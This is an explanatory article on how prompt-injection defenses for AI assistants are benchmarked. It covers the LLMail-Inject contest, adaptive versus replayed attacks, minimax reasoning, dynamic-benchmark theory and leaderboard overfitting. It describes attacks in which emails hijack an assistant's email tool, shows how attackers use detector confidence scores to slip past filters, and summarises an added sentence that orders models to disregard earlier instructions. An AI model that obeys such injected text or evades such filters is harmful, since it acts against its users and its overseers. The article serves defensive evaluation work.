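# Adaptive attacks in security challenges: what a benchmark measures when attackers can respond to updated defenses

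## What a robustness score measures, and who may respond to whom

A security benchmark for an AI system measures how often attackers can make the system do something its owner or user does not want. Testers write or collect attacks, run them against a defended system, and report a number, usually the share of attacks that succeeded. That number depends on the defense and on the rules of the test: whether the attackers knew the defense when they wrote their attacks, how many tries they had, what they could see after each try, and whether the defenders could change anything in response.

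A user asks an email assistant, built on a large language model, to summarize the ten latest messages in their inbox. Software fetches the messages and passes them to the model, which writes the summary and can also send email on the user's behalf. One of the messages comes from an attacker. It looks like a note between colleagues, but it asks the assistant to send a certain figure to an outside address. A filter between the inbox and the model flags messages that look like attacks. For the attack to work, the software has to fetch the message, the filter has to miss it, and the model has to call its email tool with the right address and content. Microsoft ran a public contest on this scenario, LLMail-Inject, and updated the defenses between its two phases. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, published by the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) in December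 2024, laid out the rules.

The attacker's message is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it reaches the model in outside data, here an email, rather than in what the user typed. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that a jailbreaker works against the intent of the model's designer, while someone who injects a prompt works against the intent of the user. A jailbreaker also usually sees every reply in the chat, whereas the sender of an email may never learn what the assistant did with it.

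Judging whether a defense held or failed requires a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. In the email case, the attacker might want one unauthorized email to go out, know what kind of filter is in use, and be able to send many messages, but be unable to change the user's question or the model's standing instructions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses against inputs that fool machine-learning models, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, claims about a defense are either impossible to falsify or easy for anyone to falsify. The threat model also limits which attacks count. An attack that relies on stealing the user's password tests the email service rather than the filter.

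### What the scores count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds, and the two can differ widely. Suppose each attempt on a given test case has a 1% chance of working. If the tester counts attempts, the ASR is 1%. If the attacker gets K independent tries and the tester counts the case as broken when any one of them works, the chance of a break is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates this chance as 98% for 392 tries.

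They chose 392 because the result of a published comparison of two jailbreak methods had depended on it. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the new method scored 89% and the older one 31%, but the new method could use the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the older one had only one. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although the two experiments used different judges of success.

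Judges' mistakes also distort the score. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average the judge's hit rate times α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers truly break half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both can still produce measured rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other if its mix of misses and false alarms differs between them. The email case mostly avoids this problem because a program can check whether the assistant called the tool and with what arguments.

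Contests can also measure the team success rate (TSR), the share of teams attempting a task that eventually solve it. The TSR can differ greatly from the ASR. In the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest, fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded from end to end, but 60% of the teams that tried one of the data-theft tasks behind a text filter solved it (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). A defender who saw only the ASR would feel much safer than the TSR justifies.

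The filter itself is scored on recall, the share of real attacks it flags, and false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither is much use alone, because a filter that flags every message has perfect recall but makes the inbox unusable. Many filters produce a confidence value and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so a defender can usually raise recall by accepting more false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to keep the FPR below 5%. Even at 5%, a user who receives a hundred harmless emails a day would lose about five of them.

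The false-positive rate also holds up better over time than recall, because attacks change to get past a filter and harmless email does not. A recall of 99% on attacks collected last year may not hold for new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that many injections that beat the detectors they tested read like routine business text, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging a lot of real business text.

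### Worst cases and averages

An ordinary machine-learning test runs a model on a sample of inputs and reports its average score. If the sample resembles the inputs the model will receive in use, the average is a fair prediction of its performance. A few hundred or a few thousand examples are often enough.

In security, a random sample of inputs doesn't represent what a system will face, because the attacker chooses the input. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who can work out which input causes the failure will trigger it every time. Testers therefore want to measure the worst case for each task, which is the most damage that any attack within the threat model could do, and then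 average over tasks.

Nobody can compute that maximum for a real language model, because nobody can try every possible email. Testers approximate it with the best attacks they can find. A successful attack proves that the defense has a hole. If a thousand attacks fail, the defense may be sound, but the attackers may also have been unimaginative or their code may have had a bug. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a measured robustness figure as an upper bound, since a better attacker may show that the true figure is lower.

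How much weight the worst case deserves depends on who the attackers are. Carlini and colleagues think tests against attacks that ignore the defense are of very limited use. Nasr and colleagues largely agree, and they deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets because they don't consider a defense strong if it can be broken with a day of rented hardware. They also grant that a detector that stops unsophisticated attackers has practical value. A company whose users mostly face copied, mass-mailed attacks would reasonably want to know the average against those too, but it should not report that average as a measure of what a determined attacker could do.

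### Assume that the attacker knows the design

To decide how much a tester should assume the attacker knows, security engineers typically use Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, originally wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The principle is practical because designs leak through staff, captured equipment and patient study, and replacing a whole design is much harder than replacing a key.

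The principle allows a secret under two conditions given by Carlini and colleagues. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Randomness that the system draws afresh for each input meets both conditions. A single random vector that the defender always adds to the model's output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. In the email case, the general workings of the filter should be treated as public, while a new random marker that the software wraps around each incoming message is closer to a secret key.

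Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing a defense's design can help an attacker. One of the defenses they attacked, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarize. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags the data as containing an injection. An automated attacker that didn't know this method succeeded in 76% of cases, partly by chancing on injections that took effect only in the first run. An attacker with full knowledge of the method wrote such injections deliberately and succeeded in 95%. Hiding the design therefore gave some protection, but MELON failed even against the attacker that didn't know it.

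### Four designs, and the question each answers

Benchmarks differ in which side may respond to the other. Four arrangements cover most of what researchers and companies do.

| Design | May attackers respond to the defense? | May defenders respond to the attacks? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | No | No | Does this defense stop these particular attacks? |
| Adaptive attacks on an unchanged defense | Yes | No | Can an attacker with this knowledge and budget get past this defense? |
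| Phased challenge | Yes | Between rounds | Once defenders have learned from one round, can attackers get past what they built? |
| Live system with continuing updates | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time | Do defenders find and close holes fast enough to keep the harm low? |

A static benchmark tests a defense against attacks fixed in advance. Such a test is inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat it, and it can show that a defense fails against known attacks, but a good score is harder to interpret. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new injections for each defense it tests, includes a case where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed. Any filter placed in front of that model would have received a nearly perfect score, even if it blocked nothing.

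An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to a particular defense, using knowledge of its design, feedback from it, or both. The defense does not change while the attackers work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses against both fixed and adaptive attacks, using the same tasks and one small model, Qwen3-4B. Defenses that had looked strongest against fixed injections let through up to 50% of attacks once an automated attacker could see the outcome of each attempt and revise. Both results can be correct, because a defense may stop every message in a fixed set and still have a weakness that none of those messages exploits.

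The word "adaptive" causes some confusion because writers apply it to both attackers and defenses. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who adapts to what the defender has done. Abdelnabi and colleagues use it for attackers too, but also for defenses that the organizers refined after seeing real attacks. Such a refinement is a defense update, and it can happen without an adaptive attacker. For example, a company might collect the emails that beat its filter, retrain the filter on them, and run the same emails again. The score will very likely improve, but only the defender has changed, and the second test is a static benchmark made up of emails the filter was trained on. Rerunning old attacks unaltered is called replay, and it is a static test even if the attackers had skillfully adapted those attacks to another defense.

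In a phased challenge, attackers work on a defense, the organizers update it using what they learned, and the attackers try again. The order matters because whoever moves last can adapt to the opponent's move. Game theory expresses this advantage as an inequality.

The second round of a phased challenge tests both the updated defense and the process that produced the update. Suppose two groups of defenders start with the same email filter and the same thousand successful attacks. One group blocks those messages and close paraphrases of them. The other notices that most of them disguise a command to the assistant as an office chore, and trains its filter to recognize any request that the user did not make. If someone replays the thousand attacks, both filters will look excellent. New attackers who know about the update will probably expose, within days, how differently the two groups learn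 from attacks. The worry about the first group is realistic. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an ASR of 2% on a static benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% with an automated search. They take this as a sign that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not carry over to attacks built for the trained model.

Testing the defense and the process together makes any improvement in the defenders' second-round results hard to explain. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several defenses at once between phases, and they state that they cannot tell how much each change contributed.

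In a live system, the rounds have no fixed boundaries. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated testing found a new class of prompt injections. The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it, and OpenAI presented it as part of a "rapid response loop". *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar process at Google DeepMind, in which adaptive attacks run continuously against successive versions of Gemini. A single ASR is a poor measure in this setting because the system it was measured on may be replaced within a month. How long a vulnerability stays open and how much harm attackers do in that time matter at least as much.

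### What the attacker can see

In any of these designs, the score can change a lot depending on what the attacker knows. The MELON experiment showed that attackers can use design documents to tailor their attacks to a defense. In LLMail-Inject, the organizers told participants how each defense worked and pointed them to public papers, but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers around each email and the name of the email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this matches practice, since real attackers can read about common defenses but rarely see a product's exact settings.

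Attackers who get feedback on each attempt can search for a working attack instead of guessing. The simplest feedback is pass or fail, but if every attempt fails, the attacker learns almost nothing about which ones came close. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents against injections, tested its own model with an automated attack optimizer that never received a signal to tell better candidates from worse ones. The paper does not present the failed runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks, which seems right. More detailed feedback eases the problem. Participants in LLMail-Inject could not read the assistant's output, but they learned which objectives each submission had met. Someone whose email passed the filter but failed to trigger the tool knew which part of the message to rewrite.

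Attackers can learn even more from confidence scores. If a filter returns a confidence of 0.93 that a message is an attack, and a small change of wording lowers that to 0.88, the attacker knows that the change helped even though the filter blocked both versions. Nasr and colleagues gave an automated attacker the detectors' confidence scores along with their flags, and it got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. They did not report the same attack without the confidence scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed to this success. Work on image classifiers gives a rough idea of how much such scores help. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on these classifiers using only the final label can rival the best attacks with full access, but need many more queries.

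Model weights give an attacker the fullest possible access. With them, an attacker can compute directly how each change to the input shifts the model's output, and can practice offline, without rate limits or a defender watching. In principle, a defense that survives an attacker with the weights also survives one without them, but not vice versa. For language models, the gain from having the weights has so far been smaller than one might expect, because text is discrete and small changes of wording have erratic effects. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient-based attacks unreliable. Against one jailbreak defense, their gradient-based attack reached a 96% success rate, and one that learned from score feedback reached 98%.

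The number of tries belongs in the same list, since the attacker can learn from each one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested current models against an automated attacker that could not see their reasoning. The most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget in the study.

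## What theory says about moving last and about repeated rounds

The advantage of moving last has an exact form. Let L(d, a) be the success rate of attack a against defense d. The attacker wants L to be high and the defender wants it to be low. For any set of attacks and any set of defenses,

max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a).

On the left-hand side, the attacker commits to an attack and the defender then picks the best defense against it. On the right-hand side, the defender commits first and the attacker picks the best attack on that defense. Most deployed systems match the right-hand side. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) uses the same order, with the defender choosing a classifier and the adversary then designing the optimal attack on it.

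Let a₁ be any attack and d₁ any defense. The best defense against a₁ holds it to at most L(d₁, a₁), because d₁ is one of the defender's options. The best attack on d₁ achieves at least L(d₁, a₁), because a₁ is one of the attacker's options. So a₁ does no better against the defender's best response than the attacker's best response does against d₁. This is true for every pair, including the attack that maximizes the left-hand side and the defense that minimizes the right-hand side.

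With the same defenses, the attack success rate can be 0 when the defender moves last and 1 when the attacker does. Suppose a company can run only one of two email filters. One catches every injection disguised as an invoice and misses every injection disguised as a calendar invitation, and the other does the reverse. If the attacker has to pick a disguise first, the company runs the matching filter and nothing gets through. If the company has to pick first, the attacker uses the disguise that its filter misses, and everything gets through.

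The company can do better by tossing a coin for each incoming email. Either disguise then works half the time, and knowing the policy doesn't help an attacker who can't see the coin. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in a finite game of this kind if both sides can choose at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a related result for classifiers whose inputs an adversary can alter slightly. Randomized classifiers can bring the error under attack arbitrarily close to what it would be if the adversary had to move first. Randomizing would help an email system less, because the attacker can send more messages. If the attacker sends ten, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%.

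The inequality also explains why a defense looks better than it is when its developer chose it with the attacks already in hand. Suppose the developer has a collection of known attacks, a₀, and picks the defense d₀ that does best against it. The reported score is L(d₀, a₀). That score can't exceed the left-hand side of the inequality, which uses the attack that is hardest to defend against. An attacker who can respond to d₀ achieves at least the right-hand side, which uses the defense that is hardest to attack. Putting these together gives

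L(d₀, a₀) ≤ max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a) ≤ max over a of L(d₀, a).

The developer's reported score is at the bottom of this chain, and the success rate of an attacker who responds is at the top. This ordering holds even if the developer is honest and competent. The chain doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be zero. Measuring it requires an experiment, such as the one Nasr and colleagues ran on Meta SecAlign.

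### Three families of attack

A small example with made-up numbers shows the results different tests give as a defense changes. Suppose injections come in only three families. Family A disguises the command as an office chore, family B imitates a message from the system's operator, and family C spreads the command over several emails. Each rate in the table is the share of attempts that succeed.

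| Defense | A | B | C | Result of replaying A | Result for an adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defense | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After an update on A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| After an update on A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After an update on B that loses the protection against A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Attackers start with family A because it works best. The defenders collect those emails, retrain the filter on them, and replay them. The success rate of the replayed emails falls twelvefold, from 0.60 to 0.05. An attacker who can respond switches to family B and succeeds at a rate of 0.30, so the update only halves that attacker's success rate.

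The defenders then add family B to the training data. The adapting attacker now has to fall back on family C and succeeds at a rate of only 0.20. Replaying A still gives 0.05, so replay misses the benefit of this update, after overstating the benefit of the earlier update on A.

The adapting attacker's column assumes someone tries all three families and notices which one works. Attackers with few tries or little feedback might stay with A for a long time, so their results would look more like replay. The column also assumes no fourth family exists. In a real contest, 0.20 would be the success rate of the best attack anyone thought of.

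In the last row, the defenders retrain the filter mostly on examples of B, and it loses its protection against A. The organizers of the next round might bar attacks that resemble earlier ones, as LLMail-Inject's second phase did with a blocklist, so that participants can't win by copying last round's successful emails. With A and B barred, participants submit C and succeed 0.20 of the time, the same rate the organizers would have reported if the filter had kept its protection against A. Their published results over the three rounds would be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, which looks like steady progress, but anyone outside the contest could send A and succeed 0.60 of the time.

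Replaying A would have exposed the regression immediately. Rerunning old attacks takes little effort and reliably shows whether an update has undone an earlier one. An organizer who bars old attacks from a round can still run them separately.

### A model of repeated rounds

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes mathematically whether repeated rounds lead to steady improvement. In a dynamic benchmark, the organizers keep adding examples that current models get wrong. Researchers on language understanding had built several, including Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, hoping that models trained on the growing collection would keep getting better.

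The model starts with a fixed distribution D, which represents all the cases that matter and how often each occurs. The organizers begin with data from a distribution D₀ that may differ from D. Each round then has three steps:

1. Model builders train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the current benchmark wrong.
2. Annotators find the cases in D that this classifier gets wrong. Shirali and colleagues assume, generously, that the annotators find all kinds of errors in proportion to how often they occur.
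3. The organizers mix these errors with the starting data and with the errors from every earlier round. The mixture is the benchmark for the next round.

At the end, the organizers combine all the classifiers by majority vote, aiming for an error on D well below ε. A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be useless if the remaining 5% contains the cases users care about most.

If the builders could reach ε = 0, three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would be right on every error that annotators had found in earlier rounds, so no two classifiers would fail on the same case. In a vote of three, at least two would always be correct.

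Real builders always leave some error, ε. Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote of three classifiers then has an error of O(ε² + ε·d), where O(...) means "at most a constant times this" and d measures how far the starting data are from D. Any two classifiers of the kind the builders use will disagree with each other at some rate on the starting data and at some rate on D, and d is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. If the starting data are representative, d is close to zero.

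The ε² comes from counting the cases on which two classifiers fail together. The argument is simplest when d = 0. Classifier 1 fails on at most ε of all cases. Classifier 2 trains on a mixture of half starting data and half classifier 1's errors. It fails on at most ε of the whole mixture, so it fails on at most 2ε of classifier 1's errors. Classifiers 1 and 2 therefore fail together on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases. Classifier 3 trains on a mixture with three parts, and the same reasoning shows that it fails together with classifier 1 on at most 3ε² of cases and with classifier 2 on at most 6ε². The vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail, so its error is at most 11ε². When d is not zero, the bound grows by 8εd.

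Ignoring constants, an ε of 5% means the error falls from 5% to 0.25%. Unrepresentative starting data can cancel much of this gain, since the term ε·d alone is 1.5% when d = 30%. The constants also matter at this level of error, since 11ε² is 2.75%, so the proof guarantees slightly less than a halving. In practice, the vote may do much better than this.

### Why further rounds can stall

Running more rounds does not bring the guaranteed error to zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that however many rounds the organizers run, and however they weight the data and the votes, there are problems on which the final vote can be wrong on at least ε²/8 of all cases even though every classifier satisfies the rules.

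The proof uses a sequence of classifiers that all fail on the same small set of cases. Each classifier also fails on a much larger set of its own, so the shared set makes up at most ε/2 of its errors. Annotators report the shared cases in every round, but these cases make up so little of the reports that the next classifier can get all of them wrong and still keep its error within the allowed ε.

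Old errors also lose weight in the mixture as the rounds go on. After 2/ε rounds, or 40 rounds at ε = 5%, the benchmark contains so many batches of old errors that at least one makes up no more than ε/2 of it. A new classifier can then repeat that whole batch and stay within the allowance. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier when it trains on new material. The filter that lost its protection against family A had the same problem.

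The barrier is a worst-case result. It shows that bad sequences exist, but a lucky one could still reach zero error. At ε = 5%, the barrier is 0.03% and the three-round guarantee is 2.75%, so later rounds could reduce the error within that range without contradicting either theorem. However, organizers can't assume that running more rounds will keep reducing the error.

Disputed or wrong labels make things worse. Suppose a share δ of all cases has labels no better than coin flips. Every classifier is wrong on about half of these cases, and annotators report those errors. With δ = 10% and ε = 5%, random labels account for errors on 5% of all cases and genuine mistakes for at most another 5%, so at least half of the reported errors are noise. When the organizers mix these reports equally with the starting data, at least 30% of the new benchmark consists of cases that nobody can learn. Shirali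 and colleagues prove that whenever δ is larger than ε, a substantial part of the benchmark stays concentrated on such cases for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε.

A security contest could have the same problem if an unreliable judge decided which attacks succeeded. Defenders would then train on attacks that were counted as successes but did no harm. LLMail-Inject is less exposed to this problem because a program checked the tool calls.

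Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design to get past the ε² barrier. The organizers run the three-round process and treat the resulting vote as a single model. Annotators look for that model's errors, which the organizers add to the starting data for another three-round process. After a third run, the organizers take a vote among the three resulting models. The error is O(ε³ + ε²·d), which is 0.0125% for ε = 5% and d = 0, ignoring constants.

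Because of its large constant, the hierarchical design's proven error bound of 543ε³ is 6.8% at ε = 5%, so it guarantees no improvement on what the builders had at the start. The hierarchical guarantee is better than the three-round one only when ε is below about 2%. The design also needs nine rounds of model building, and the organizers can't run the three processes at the same time, because annotators working independently might keep finding the same errors. Shirali and colleagues also construct cases with an error of at least ε³/2, which rules out the ε⁴ guarantee one might hope to get by squaring the error twice.

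### What happened in simulations

Shirali and colleagues simulated the three-step loop on two existing datasets to find out whether bad sequences arise without anyone constructing them. CIFAR-10 consists of small color images in ten classes. SNLI consists of pairs of English sentences, labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They first trained a base model on each dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so that a perfect solution existed. In each round, they then trained a new classifier and gave more weight to the examples earlier classifiers had got wrong.

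They ran the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, each time from different random starting points. On both datasets, the average error of the majority vote stopped falling before it reached zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing well tended to keep doing well, and runs that were doing badly did not recover with more rounds.

The researchers also measured how closely each run resembled the bad sequence from their proof, by checking whether pairs of classifiers made their shared mistakes on the same cases that the final vote got wrong. The resemblance after four rounds in one set of runs, and after six in the other, correlated with the error many rounds later (r = 0.46 and r = 0.68). The vote's own error at those early points hardly predicted the later error. So the construction in the proof seems to describe something that happens in training. But the networks had only 40,000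 and 120,000 adjustable parameters, and the simulations provide little evidence about where a modern language model would level off.

### An attacker chooses the cases

These results don't carry over directly to security, because Shirali and colleagues measure error on a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs. If a filter fails on one email in 400, an attacker who finds such an email can send it to everyone.

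The three-round guarantee is therefore much weaker as a security claim. It might still make attacks harder, since an attacker has to find one of the remaining errors. An attacker who guesses at random, with a 0.25% chance of success per try, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 400 tries. At 5% per try, success would be practically certain. An attacker with feedback would need fewer tries.

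The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not the latest classifier, so a company that replaces its old filter with a retrained one isn't running the system the theorem describes. It could keep the old filters and block any email that any one filter flags, which would preserve everything the old filters had learned. But this would cause more false alarms, since three filters that each flag 5% of harmless email could together flag up to 15%.

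The barrier is more worrying for security than the guarantee is reassuring. In the proof, every classifier and every possible vote among them fails on the shared set. That set would give an attacker a vulnerability that survives every update. Annotators report it in every round, but builders only have to keep their average error low, and the shared set hardly affects the average.

Security teams can instead refuse to release an update that fails on any attack they already know about, however rare. This is standard regression testing, and it removes the room for error that the proof depends on, at least for the recorded attacks. It doesn't ensure that the filter has learned anything more general, since a filter can memorize a thousand recorded emails and still miss a paraphrase of any of them. Shirali and colleagues ignore the difference between a sample and the full distribution behind it,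 and they leave the robustness of the resulting models to future work.

Real attackers also differ from the model's annotators, who find every kind of error in proportion to its frequency. Contest participants look for whatever scores points, and many will copy a method that works. Defenders can therefore end a round with thousands of attacks that exploit one weakness and none that exploit another. The model's assumptions are optimistic for a phased security challenge, so its conclusion that progress can stall applies at least as strongly there.

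### Repeated feedback from one test set

Repeated testing can also inflate a score even when no attacker responds. Suppose a filter catches 90% of all attacks of a certain kind, and its developer tests it on a random sample of 400. Chance will typically move the measured recall by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If the developer tries 100 equally good versions that make independent errors and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will score about 94%, even though its true recall is still 90%.

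A statistician can correct for this if the developer fixed all 100 versions in advance. In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next, so every new version contains some information about the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) quantify the added difficulty in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The amount of data needed for accurate answers grows only with the logarithm of m when an analyst fixes m questions in advance, but it can grow in proportion to m when each question may depend on earlier answers and the answers are plain averages over the data.

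The effect can make pure noise look like a finding. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. Imitating a common procedure, they picked the 500 attributes that correlated most strongly with the labels in the training data, keeping only those whose correlation the test data confirmed, and combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the same test data was over 63%.

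*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone could do this on purpose in a machine-learning competition. Participants submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how well each list matches the hidden labels. A participant who knows nothing about the problem can submit random lists, keep those that match more than half the labels, and combine them by majority vote. Each list kept is slightly better than chance on the hidden labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the false improvement grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. In the paper's simulation, the combined list scored far better than chance on the 4,000 hidden labels used by the leaderboard, but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

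Under their remedy, the Ladder, the leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so the participant learns little about the hidden labels, and the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Participants can get around the limit by opening several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

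Dwork and colleagues propose a related method in their 2015 paper. A developer who asks for a test score gets the training score back if the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the test score with some random noise added, and the number of such answers is limited. On the coin-flip data, this method gave accuracy estimates within about four percentage points of the truth. The 2014 paper also shows that, with suitable precautions, the amount of data needed depends mainly on how many times the developer looks at results and adjusts. A developer who tests a thousand versions in two batches needs far less data than one who looks at the results after every test.

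The evidence on how often participants overfit to the public leaderboard in real competitions is mixed. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, ranks final entries on data that participants have received no feedback on. Dwork and colleagues write that comparing these results with the public leaderboard frequently reveals significant overfitting. But Blum and Hardt found very little in one Kaggle contest on photo quality, which had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The public and final scores differed no more than chance would produce. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their best one are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own.

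In security, the developer of a defense can overfit in this way by testing version after version on the same published set of attacks. A new random sample of attacks from the same source would reveal the overfitting, but not how well the defense does against attackers who respond to it.

Limiting feedback also has opposite effects depending on who receives it. On a leaderboard for defenses, hiding small changes in the score makes the results more accurate because it keeps developers from fitting their filters to the test set. In a contest for attackers, the same rule would hide the small improvements that participants use to learn which changes of wording helped. Fewer attacks would succeed, and the defense would look stronger than it is against attackers who can get that information elsewhere.

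## Fixed attack sets and what their scores can show

Developers testing a defense usually start with a published set of attacks. To build most sets of prompt injections, researchers list user requests and attacker goals, combine each request with each goal, and phrase the attacker's instructions in one of a few standard wordings, or templates.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts with 17 user requests that make an agent fetch text an outsider could have written, such as a product review or a shared note. GPT-4 drafted the requests, the fetched text with a blank for the attacker's instruction, and 62 attacker instructions. About 30% of these instructions lacked a detail that the harmful tool call needed, so the researchers added it by hand to keep the attack from failing for reasons unrelated to security. Putting every instruction into every blank gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 tests.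 An "enhanced" version adds the same sentence before every instruction, ordering the model to disregard what it was told earlier.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates whole applications, with an inbox, a calendar or a bank account that the agent can change. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four such environments, and pairing them within each environment gives 629 tests. After each run, a program checks whether the agent transferred the money or sent the email. The researchers avoided using a language model as a judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

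| Benchmark | How the tests arise | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 17 user requests × 62 attacker instructions | 1,054 |
| AgentDojo (first version) | 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, paired within four environments | 629 |
| BIPIA | About 50 attack templates in many contexts and positions | About 35,000 |
| WASP | 2 attack templates | 84 |

The template counts for BIPIA and WASP come from Abdelnabi and colleagues, who compared LLMail-Inject with earlier benchmarks. BIPIA tests how a model responds to instructions planted in text it processes, and WASP tests agents that use websites.

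Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo's attacks separate pieces of code so that researchers could replace them, including with attacks that adapt to a defense. But many researchers run only the built-in attacks, which makes AgentDojo a static benchmark, however realistic its simulated inbox is. The benchmark has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of user task and attacker goal. AgentDojo scores from different years may therefore not cover the same tests.

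Jailbreak benchmarks such as HarmBench can fix the attack method instead of the attack text. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that some jailbreak methods are optimizers that write new text for each target model, while the prompt injections in common use in 2024 were generic. An optimizer's attack is adaptive only if the tester runs the optimizer against the defense being tested, rather than replaying text it produced for another model.

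### How much a large test count is worth

Tests that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated tests. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. Suppose a benchmark has k templates with m tests each, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tests that share a template. For estimating how often attacks of this general kind succeed, the k × m tests are worth as much as

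n_eff = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. BIPIA has about 700 tests per template. If ρ were only 0.1, its 35,000 tests would be worth about 490 independent ones, and if ρ were 0.5, about 100. WASP's 84 tests would be worth about 16 at ρ = 0.1. These values of ρ are assumptions, and the true ones will differ between models. Adding scenarios helps less and less, because n_eff can never exceed k/ρ. With 50 templates and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 500.

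All 629 AgentDojo pairings are useful if the tester wants to know whether an agent falls for one particular wording across many office tasks. But a run with one wording is a sample of one if the tester wants to know whether the agent falls for prompt injections in general, because adding office tasks won't show how it would handle a different wording.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on its wording. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on GPT-4o, and the one they had written themselves clearly beat the other three. Choosing the best of the four for each test raised the success rate by another 10%. In InjecAgent, adding one sentence to the attacks reversed the ranking of two models. Without the sentence, 11.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude-2 and 6.6% against a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use. With it, the rates were 3.4% and 7.1%. For a GPT-4 agent without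 that fine-tuning, the same sentence raised the rate from 24% to 47%.

Different templates can also rely on the same approach. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts injections into six approaches to influencing the model: giving it a direct order, faking a trusted source, disguising the text, applying social pressure, inventing a scenario, and dictating the form of the answer. The templates in four widely used agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, use two to four of these approaches, and none invents a scenario.

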